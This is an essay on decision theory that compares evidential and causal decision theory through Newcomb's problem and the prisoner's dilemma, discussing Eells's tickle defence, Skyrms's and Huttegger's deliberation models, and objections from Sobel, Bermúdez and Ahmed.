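Jeffrey discusses the corresponding version of Newcomb's problem in an online book chapter, *Chapter 4: Decision*. He says that if the correlation is perfect and stays perfect, one-boxing remains preferable "up to the very moment of decision". He finds such a correlation hard to accept as a real possibility.

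Skyrms shows that Ann could not coherently reason her way out of a perfect correlation. If she is certain that she and Ben will act alike, she should be willing to give away a ticket that pays a dollar if they act differently. If deliberation later persuades her that they might differ, she should be willing to pay something to get the ticket back, and so she loses money whatever happens. To avoid this, she must keep assigning zero probability to a mismatch, which keeps g at 1 for as long as both acts are possible.

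Skyrms uses this reasoning to prove a general result about models of deliberation in which the probabilities of states given acts change continuously. No such model is both coherent and able to bring EDT and CDT into agreement from every coherent starting point. He allows that a defender of EDT might reply that certain special kinds of rational agent should not start with such extreme beliefs.

Another of Skyrms's results is more favourable to Eells. Suppose Ann knows from the outset that she will do whatever has the highest causal expected value. She must then be certain that she will defect, since cooperating never has the highest. EDT therefore leaves the value of cooperating undefined and cannot recommend it over defecting. But the conflict between EDT and CDT disappears here because Ann is sure that she will follow CDT, so the result is not much help to someone who hoped to rely on EDT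 alone.

### Thinking it over

Exact duplicates are an extreme case, and Eells's defence might still work for partners who are only similar. But the defence would need an account of how Ann gets from her first thoughts, when her choice is evidence about Ben, to a state in which her choice is no longer evidence about him.

Jeffrey answered that a person acts on the beliefs and desires she has "at the end of deliberation" (quoted by Huttegger), not on those she began with. This reasoning was behind his remark about the prisoner who knows his own decision. Ann may begin by thinking that cooperating would be good news about Ben, but by the time she has made up her mind, she has already received the news.

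In 1982 Skyrms showed that deliberation need not end this way. In his model, as Huttegger presents it, Ann has a changing probability x that she will defect. It follows two rules:

- x rises when defecting has the higher evidential value, falls when cooperating does, and stays where it is when they tie.
- g shrinks smoothly to zero as x approaches either 0 or 1.

The first rule reflects Ann's belief that she will do whatever EDT recommends. The second reflects the idea that as she becomes sure what she will do, she learns about her own inclinations, so her act gives her less new evidence. Without the second rule, g would stay high and she would become more and more confident that she will cooperate.

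Suppose, for illustration, that g = 3.2x(1 − x), although Skyrms's argument doesn't depend on a particular formula. Then g is 0.8 when Ann is evenly undecided and zero when she is certain of either act. As before, EDT favours cooperating if and only if g is greater than the stake ratio, 0.001.

| Probability of defecting (x) | Evidential dependence (g) | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 799,000 |
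| 0.01 | 0.032 | 30,680 |
| 0.001 | 0.0032 | 2,197 |
| 0.0003 | 0.001 | about 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | −680 |

Suppose Ann starts out undecided. Cooperating looks much better, so she becomes more confident that she will cooperate. This shrinks g until, at an x of about 0.0003, the two acts tie and she stops. If she became any surer, defecting would look better and her confidence would fall back. She therefore remains almost sure that she will cooperate but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

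The same thing happens if her initial probability of defecting is anywhere between about 0.0003 and 0.9997. If it starts below 0.0003, it rises to the same sticking point. She becomes certain of defecting only if it starts above 0.9997. At the sticking point, EDT permits either act, but CDT forbids cooperating.

The trap is unusually wide because Lewis's payoffs are so lopsided. If the prize were two thousand dollars, the stake ratio would be 0.5. By the same formula, Ann would then stick at an x of about 0.19, and any start above about 0.81 would lead her to defect.

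The urn model in Jeffrey's chapter gives a less arbitrary reason for g to shrink in this way. If we apply it to Ann and Ben, each draws a ticket marked "cooperate" or "defect" from the same urn. At first Ann considers all proportions of the two kinds equally likely. Her own draw is then considerable evidence about Ben's, and g is one third. As she becomes convinced that nearly all the tickets are of one kind, her draw becomes weaker evidence about his. But g falls to 0.001 only when she is about 99.9% sure what she will draw. If she also followed Skyrms's first rule from an undecided start, she would get stuck at about a 0.1% probability of defecting.

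### Getting past the tie

In his 1984 reply to Skyrms, Eells kept the assumption that g vanishes as the agent becomes certain, but replaced the rule that moves her towards the act that currently looks better. His agent also feels some urgency to act, which grows the longer she deliberates. Eells argued that she would end up two-boxing.

Huttegger objects that an agent's impatience is not among the preferences that EDT evaluates, and that Eells had therefore in effect devised a new decision theory. He also finds it unclear why urgency should lead to two-boxing in particular. In the invented example, Ann gets stuck when she is 99.97% sure that she will cooperate, so if she were just in a hurry, cooperating would seem the obvious way to finish.

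Huttegger's own solution keeps Skyrms's first rule and changes the second. In his model, p and q, the probabilities that Ben cooperates given each of Ann's acts, move steadily closer together as she deliberates. This happens however sure she is of what she will do, and even when the acts tie. Once p and q are equal, they stay equal.

Suppose that g starts at 0.8 and halves with every round of reflection. For nine rounds it stays above 0.001, so Ann becomes more confident that she will cooperate. After the tenth it is about 0.0008, and defecting looks better from then on. Ann becomes less confident that she will cooperate, and eventually she is certain that she will defect. Her final estimate of how likely Ben is to cooperate depends on the details of the model, but it does not affect her choice.

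Huttegger argues for the change on the ground that Skyrms stops the process too early. At the sticking point Ann's act is still evidence about Ben's, so she may still have something to learn by thinking, and the tie between her acts is no reason to suppose otherwise. He adds that the sticking point is fragile, because even if deliberation did stop there, any slight further drop in g would make defecting better and restart her deliberation.

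This seems right as a criticism of Skyrms's model. It is less clear that reflection keeps reducing g, as Huttegger assumes in his model. He says the assumption is reasonable if the agent believes that thinking will eventually reveal everything her act could tell her. She also needs enough time. In the example, EDT would still recommend cooperating if Ann had to act after nine rounds. Exact duplicates remain a problem, because a perfect correlation cannot coherently fade. Huttegger notes that in many versions of his model only agents who start away from the extreme values are sure to end up two-boxing.

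Huttegger recognises that g may also stay above the stake ratio after reflection if the agent thinks hidden factors influence what she does. Correlated slips are a simple example, since Ann cannot discover by thinking whether her hand is about to slip. Huttegger thinks such an agent is in an uncomfortable position whichever theory she follows. Under CDT she should still defect, but she would not believe that her own reasons fully determine what she does, and he suggests that she "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons".

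Jeffrey's chapter draws a more radical conclusion from similar considerations. In its example, two prisoners, Alma and Boris, share some characteristic that influences whether each confesses. Alma shouldn't rely on her initial estimate of how well her act predicts Boris's, because that estimate will change as she deliberates. Jeffrey thinks she isn't really facing a decision, so he doesn't conclude that she should confess. In his view, she just doesn't know what is already moving her. That would protect EDT from the counterexample, but only by denying that someone who is free to confess or stay silent has a choice to make.

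Even where Huttegger's model works, it does not reconcile EDT and CDT in general. Sobel's popcorn case had already raised doubts about choices without a dominant act, though Eells argued in *The popcorn problem* (1989) that it was not a counterexample. Khan finds a further difficulty with unstable choices, in which an act looks worse as the agent becomes more confident that she will do it.

Khan's example is Death in Damascus. Death, a reliable predictor, has an appointment with Tereza tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and will die if she is where Death expects her. Survival adds 10 to her utility, and fleeing reduces it by 1. According to one version of CDT that models deliberation, she should flee with probability 0.474.

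Khan applies Huttegger's model to Tereza's probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays and her probability that he is there given that she flees. Khan assumes that the two move towards each other at the same rate, so their sum never changes. If the sum is more than 0.9, she becomes certain that she will stay, and if it is less, that she will flee. Her decision therefore depends entirely on her initial beliefs. Ann's decision does not depend on her initial beliefs in this way, because her two acts tie at a particular *difference* between p and q, and deliberation in Huttegger's model shrinks the gap between p and q until she prefers to defect.

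## Whether real prisoner's dilemmas divide the two theories

Lewis wanted the prisoner's dilemma to show that EDT and CDT disagree about choices that people really face. This requires the dilemma to have the same structure as Newcomb's problem. It also requires real players, even after taking account of what they know about themselves, to treat their own choice as evidence about their partner's, with an evidential dependence, g, above the stake ratio, r. Lewis's critics have mostly attacked the claim about structure, but the claim about players' beliefs is more doubtful.

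### Partners who agree for separate reasons

Sobel denied the claim about structure in *Not every prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem* (1985). His argument, which Badici (2023) sets out in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, concerns players who are nearly certain that they will both make the same choice. Sobel accepted that psychological twins face a Newcomb problem. But a player might also expect a match because she has unrelated reasons for predicting her own choice and her partner's.

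Suppose, for instance, that Ann is 99% sure that she will defect. She is also 99% sure that Ben will, but only because his sister has told her that he always does. The probability that they act alike is then about 98%. But if Ann cooperated, she would learn nothing about Ben, and would still give him only a 1% chance of cooperating. Both p and q are 0.01, so g is zero. Cooperating is worth 10,000 under EDT and defecting is worth 11,000, so EDT favours defecting, as CDT does.

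Lewis's threshold already covers this case. He measured resemblance by averaging the chance of a match if Ann cooperates, here 1%, and the chance if she defects, here 99%, rather than by the overall chance of a match. The average is 50%, no better than chance, so this is one of the "non-problems" that Lewis conceded in his footnote. He would still let us call it a version of Newcomb's problem and Sobel would not, but they need not disagree about anything else.

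Badici defends Lewis in another way. He accepts Sobel's examples, but says that Lewis was interested in partners who *reason* alike, not partners who merely reach the same decision. If Sobel had required similar reasoning, Badici argues, his condition for the prisoner's dilemma would have been the same as his condition for Newcomb's problem. This claim is too strong, as the example of the trusting and wary people shows. Ann is certain that Ben is of her own type, but once she knows which type that is, g is zero. Similar reasoning makes her choice evidence about Ben's only while she still has something to learn about that reasoning.

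### Four outcomes or two

In 2013, José Luis Bermúdez went further and argued that the beliefs that give Newcomb's problem its force prevent a choice from being a prisoner's dilemma.

Lewis treats Ben's choice as a process that could predict Ann's. Bermúdez thinks this works only if Ben is a reliable replica of Ann. Since a decision problem depends partly on what the agent believes, Ann must also be highly confident that he is. But then she cannot take seriously the two outcomes in which they act differently. She is left with two outcomes, a million if both cooperate and a thousand if both defect, so she does not face a prisoner's dilemma.

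Van Basshuysen (2017) reports in *Book review* that Bermúdez, in a 2015 chapter, compared Lewis's reasoning to a familiar fallacy, the "symmetry argument". On this argument, rational players in a symmetrical game must choose alike, so only the matching outcomes are possible and both players should cooperate. The argument fails because it replaces the original game with a different one.

Badici replies that Bermúdez misreads Lewis. Lewis's general condition requires only that the million depend on *some* potentially predictive process. Ben's choice is such a process even if it is a poor one, so Lewis doesn't need to assume anything about how reliable it is.

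The arithmetic supports Badici. Suppose Ann is undecided and thinks Ben is 60% likely to do as she does. The two outcomes in which they make the same choice then have a probability of 30% each, and the other two have a probability of 20% each. Ann has good reason to take all four seriously, and EDT still favours cooperating.

Bermúdez's argument has more force when the stake ratio is high. In one of Badici's examples, the prize is $1,100 and the sure gain is $1,000, so EDT and CDT disagree only if the average reliability exceeds 95.45%, which requires Ann to think a mismatch is quite unlikely.

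Even so, it is hard to see why this should stop her from being in a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting would still bring her an extra $1,000 whatever Ben does, and Lewis would have her defect even against an exact duplicate. Bermúdez's reasoning would also apply to Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a review of a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Weirich (2015) notes that evidentialists reduce that version to a choice between $1 million and $1,000, while causalists still insist on taking both boxes. So EDT and CDT disagree partly about whether Ann may ignore the mismatches, and the two puzzles are alike in this respect.

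### Predictors and players

Bermúdez later gave another reason for distinguishing the two puzzles. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann faces what game theorists call a *strategic* choice, because Ben has his own aims and may be thinking about what she will do. Bermúdez regarded Newcomb's problem as *parametric*, meaning that only the agent's choice varies and her surroundings fix everything else. In his view, the predictor in effect knows what Ann will do, doesn't really choose anything, and has no preferences among the outcomes.

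Badici answers that a reliable forecast is not knowledge, that the predictor could have forecast otherwise, and that anyone making a prediction would rather be right. But a predictor who cares only about being right is equally happy with a correct forecast of either act, whereas Ben would much prefer that both players cooperate. Sobel similarly argued in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* that the predictor has a prisoner's preferences in some versions of the story but not in others.

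Lewis claimed only that each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem, so he doesn't need the predictor to be a player. In Ann's decision, Ben's choice is a state of the world with a certain probability, and his aims matter only because they affect that probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that standard game theory assumes the players are rational and know this about each other. If Ann also believes that rational people defect, she should be certain that Ben will defect. Then p and q are both zero, and under EDT she should defect. The textbook version of the dilemma is therefore another of Lewis's "non-problems".

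Lewis's argument about structure survives these objections, as long as we keep his concession in mind. Badici also concludes that Newcomb problems are "ubiquitous", and says that where EDT and CDT agree, we can easily adjust the parameters until they conflict. We can adjust the payoffs in a story, but no payoffs will produce a conflict if g is zero, and we cannot adjust what a real person ought to believe about a real partner.

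Even the premise that prisoner's dilemmas are common is open to dispute. Van Basshuysen reports that Anna Alexandrova and Robert Northcott think very few real situations have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Daniel Hausman, in the same volume, warns that people who seem to be in one may care about more than the money in the table. Someone who gives up a thousand dollars because she values cooperating may not be choosing a dominated act.

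### Ahmed on smoking

Eells wanted to show that EDT agrees with CDT. Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), holds that EDT is right even where the theories disagree, and Weirich notes that he endorses the main argument for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed needs the tickle defence only where EDT would otherwise give advice that nearly everyone considers wrong.

The best-known example is the fictional smoking case. In Ahmed's version, a lesion is the common cause of smoking and cancer, and Susan is deciding whether to smoke. Ahmed argues that the lesion plausibly makes people smoke only through the beliefs and desires they have before deciding. If Susan knows enough about her own beliefs and desires, the tickle defence works and EDT permits smoking.

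Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which the common cause also affects whether people carry out their intentions. Ahmed replies that in that case Susan's real options are to refrain or to *try* to smoke. Trying is not evidence of the lesion, so under EDT she should try.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, accepts this reply but doubts that a rational person must know her own desires. According to decision theory, people should choose what is best given their beliefs and desires. Someone could do this reliably without knowing what they are.

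Ahmed also has an argument that requires Susan to know less about herself. Suppose EDT did imply that she should not smoke. Suppose also that she knows smoking would be worse news than refraining, and that if she refrains, it will be for this reason. Then she would learn from refraining only that she responds to such news, and nothing about whether she has the lesion, so smoking would not be worse news after all.

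Schwarz constructs a case to which Ahmed's argument does not apply. In it, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that people with the gene would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Other people have at most a weak desire to smoke. Susan lacks the gene but doesn't know it. Since everyone with the gene smokes, refraining would be excellent evidence that she is healthy, so according to EDT she should refrain. Ahmed's argument does not apply because she doesn't know her own preferences well enough to know that smoking is worse news.

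The case is strange because the desire is overwhelming, yet Susan can't tell whether she has it. Schwarz himself is not fully convinced that it is coherent. But a less extreme case might make the same point. Susan is weighing a small pleasure against a very large harm, so the stake ratio is low, and a slight doubt about the strength of her desire could be enough to make not smoking the better choice under EDT. Lewis raised this difficulty for Eells.

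### Ahmed on the prisoner's dilemma

Ahmed rejects most of the other supposed real-life examples too, including some from economics. Ziegler, in *Newcomb dilemma in development management*, argues that Ahmed's treatment of the economic cases doesn't carry over to an imaginary contest between Toyota and Tesla over electric motors. According to Schwarz, the only realistic Newcomb problems that Ahmed accepts are versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

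Ahmed uses Lewis's payoffs and arrives at the same threshold. His players, Alice and Bob, sit strapped to chairs facing in opposite directions.

If Alice and Bob were alike only in their beliefs and desires, the tickle defence would apply to them as it does to Susan. But Ahmed argues that Alice can reasonably suspect that they are also alike in how they reason or carry out their decisions. However well she knows her beliefs and desires, the result of her reasoning may then still be evidence about what Bob will do.

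She does not have to be confident of this. Suppose she thinks there is just a 1% chance that she and Bob share a habit of thought that will lead them to the same choice, whichever it is, and that their choices are otherwise unrelated. Then g is 0.01, ten times the stake ratio, and EDT favours cooperating by 9,000. Any probability above one in a thousand would be enough. Eells and Sober would say that a rational Alice is aware of her deliberation as well as her beliefs and desires. But she could be aware of every step and still not know what she will choose until she has finished deliberating.

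This is a good reason to doubt that Eells's defence covers real prisoner's dilemmas. It also raises a problem for Ahmed. If Alice may suspect a hidden likeness in reasoning, Susan may suspect that the lesion affects how she reasons. Ahmed could answer that people plainly do resemble one another in how they think, while nothing we know about smoking suggests that a lesion would work this way. Susan's suspicion is then less likely to be true than Alice's, but with similar stakes she too would need to give it a probability of only about one in a thousand for it to count against smoking. If she can't rule it out, Ahmed may have to say that she shouldn't smoke.

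### What people expect of each other

Ahmed thinks the *false consensus effect*, the tendency to take one's own preferences as a sign of how common they are, gives us reason to believe that many real people reason like Alice. He argues that such reasoning can be perfectly rational, despite the effect's name. That seems right, since a person's own choice is a sample, though a very small one, of how people choose.

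However, the effect does not show that g is above zero for people who know their own minds. Suppose all the trusting and wary people know their own type and know that their partner shares it. Trusting people then put the chance that their partner will cooperate at 80%, and wary people put it at 20%. Because most cooperators are trusting and most defectors are wary, a survey would find that cooperators put this chance at 68% on average and defectors at 32%. This would look like a strong false consensus effect, but none of these people would have reason to treat their own act as further evidence of what their partner will do, so under EDT they should all defect.

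The same problem affects some experiments on a version of the dilemma in which people can decline to play. Orbell and Dawes, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, found that when players expected cooperation, it was because they tended to cooperate themselves, not because they could read their opponent's character. But a player can know her tendencies before she chooses. The encyclopedia also reports that real twins cooperate more than strangers do, apparently without reasoning that their own choice is evidence about their twin's. Perhaps they care more about each other.

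A better test would compare pairs of players who had reported the same beliefs, desires and inclinations beforehand. If their choices were still correlated, this self-knowledge would not be enough to screen off one player's choice from the other's. With Lewis's payoffs, however, the relevant correlation is so small that detecting it would take millions of pairs.

Schwarz proposes an experiment that might produce a much stronger dependence. You take a pill that stops you from forming memories for a few minutes. An experimenter then shows you a transparent box with $10 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000 or nothing, and promises to give your winnings to your favourite charity. The experimenter says you faced the same choice yesterday but don't remember it because you had taken the same pill. The opaque box is full if you left the $10 yesterday and empty if you took it.

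In effect, your partner is yourself a day earlier. Schwarz thinks that, under suitable circumstances, many people would be more than 80% confident that the story was true. Because the stake ratio is 0.01, they would only need to believe that they are slightly inclined to repeat themselves. Introspection might not help much, because knowing what you believe and want today doesn't tell you what you concluded from those beliefs and desires yesterday.

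### Who gets richer

If cases like these occur, they refute Eells's claim that EDT and CDT agree, but not Ahmed's conclusion that realistic cases provide no good objection to EDT. In the medical cases, he thinks EDT doesn't give the bad advice its critics attribute to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, EDT does disagree with CDT, but it is not obvious that Alice should take the thousand. Ahmed also argues that she should leave it, partly because he finds strange discontinuities in what CDT recommends.

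His more general argument for one-boxing, that one-boxers end up richer on average, also applies to prisoner's dilemmas between partners who are alike. Defenders of CDT reply that this comparison is unfair, because more of the cooperators had cooperative partners. Among people whose partners cooperated, and also among people whose partners defected, defectors always got a thousand dollars more than cooperators.

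In a 2018 essay, Ahmed agrees that we should compare people who had the same opportunities, but proposes a different test of what counts as an opportunity. On his test, a prize is an opportunity for Ann if her confidence that she will get it depends on what she currently intends to do. All players who see their partners as like themselves then have the same opportunities, and the cooperators are still richer. Spencer, in *Classical Philosophical Arguments*, objects that we could then improve people's opportunities just by deluding them. If we convinced poor people that hard work would make them rich, they would, on Ahmed's test, have the opportunity to become rich even if it was impossible.

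### Finding out before choosing

In the same 2018 collection, Bermúdez's essay *Does Newcomb's problem really exist?* argues, as Gallow explains in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, that in realistic cases the agent can obtain all the readily available information about the prediction before she chooses. She then learns nothing new about it from her act, so EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does. Gallow notes that this is close to the tickle defence, though Eells was defending EDT and Bermúdez was denying that realistic Newcomb problems exist. Spencer attributes to Bermúdez the stronger claim that an ideal agent could not possibly face a Newcomb problem.

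Part of the disagreement is over words, since, as Gallow notes, contributors to the collection use the term "Newcomb problem" inconsistently. Bermúdez applies it only to choices on which EDT and CDT disagree. He accepts that people face the kinds of choice that others would call Newcomb problems, but denies that the two theories disagree about them. For example, someone who decides to vote gets evidence that people like her are voting too, although her own vote will almost certainly make no difference to the result.

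Whether they do depends on how much the voter can find out. She can read the polls and consider how keen she feels, but she can't see how many like-minded people will make the effort to vote on the day, so she may still learn something about them when she finds herself putting on her coat. Ann has even less to go on, because she is alone in a room and can investigate only herself. In her case Bermúdez's claim adds little to Eells's. Both require her to learn enough to bring g down to 0.001 or less, and readily available information may not be enough to do that.

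In another essay from the collection, Reuben Stern concludes that EDT and CDT differ over what choosing is, rather than over the principles of rational choice. If an agent thinks she can choose in a way that the predictor could not have foreseen, EDT recommends two-boxing in that way. If she thinks her choice will be predictable however she makes it, EDT recommends one-boxing. Gallow replies that predictability matters only to the evidentialist, since CDT recommends two-boxing in either case.
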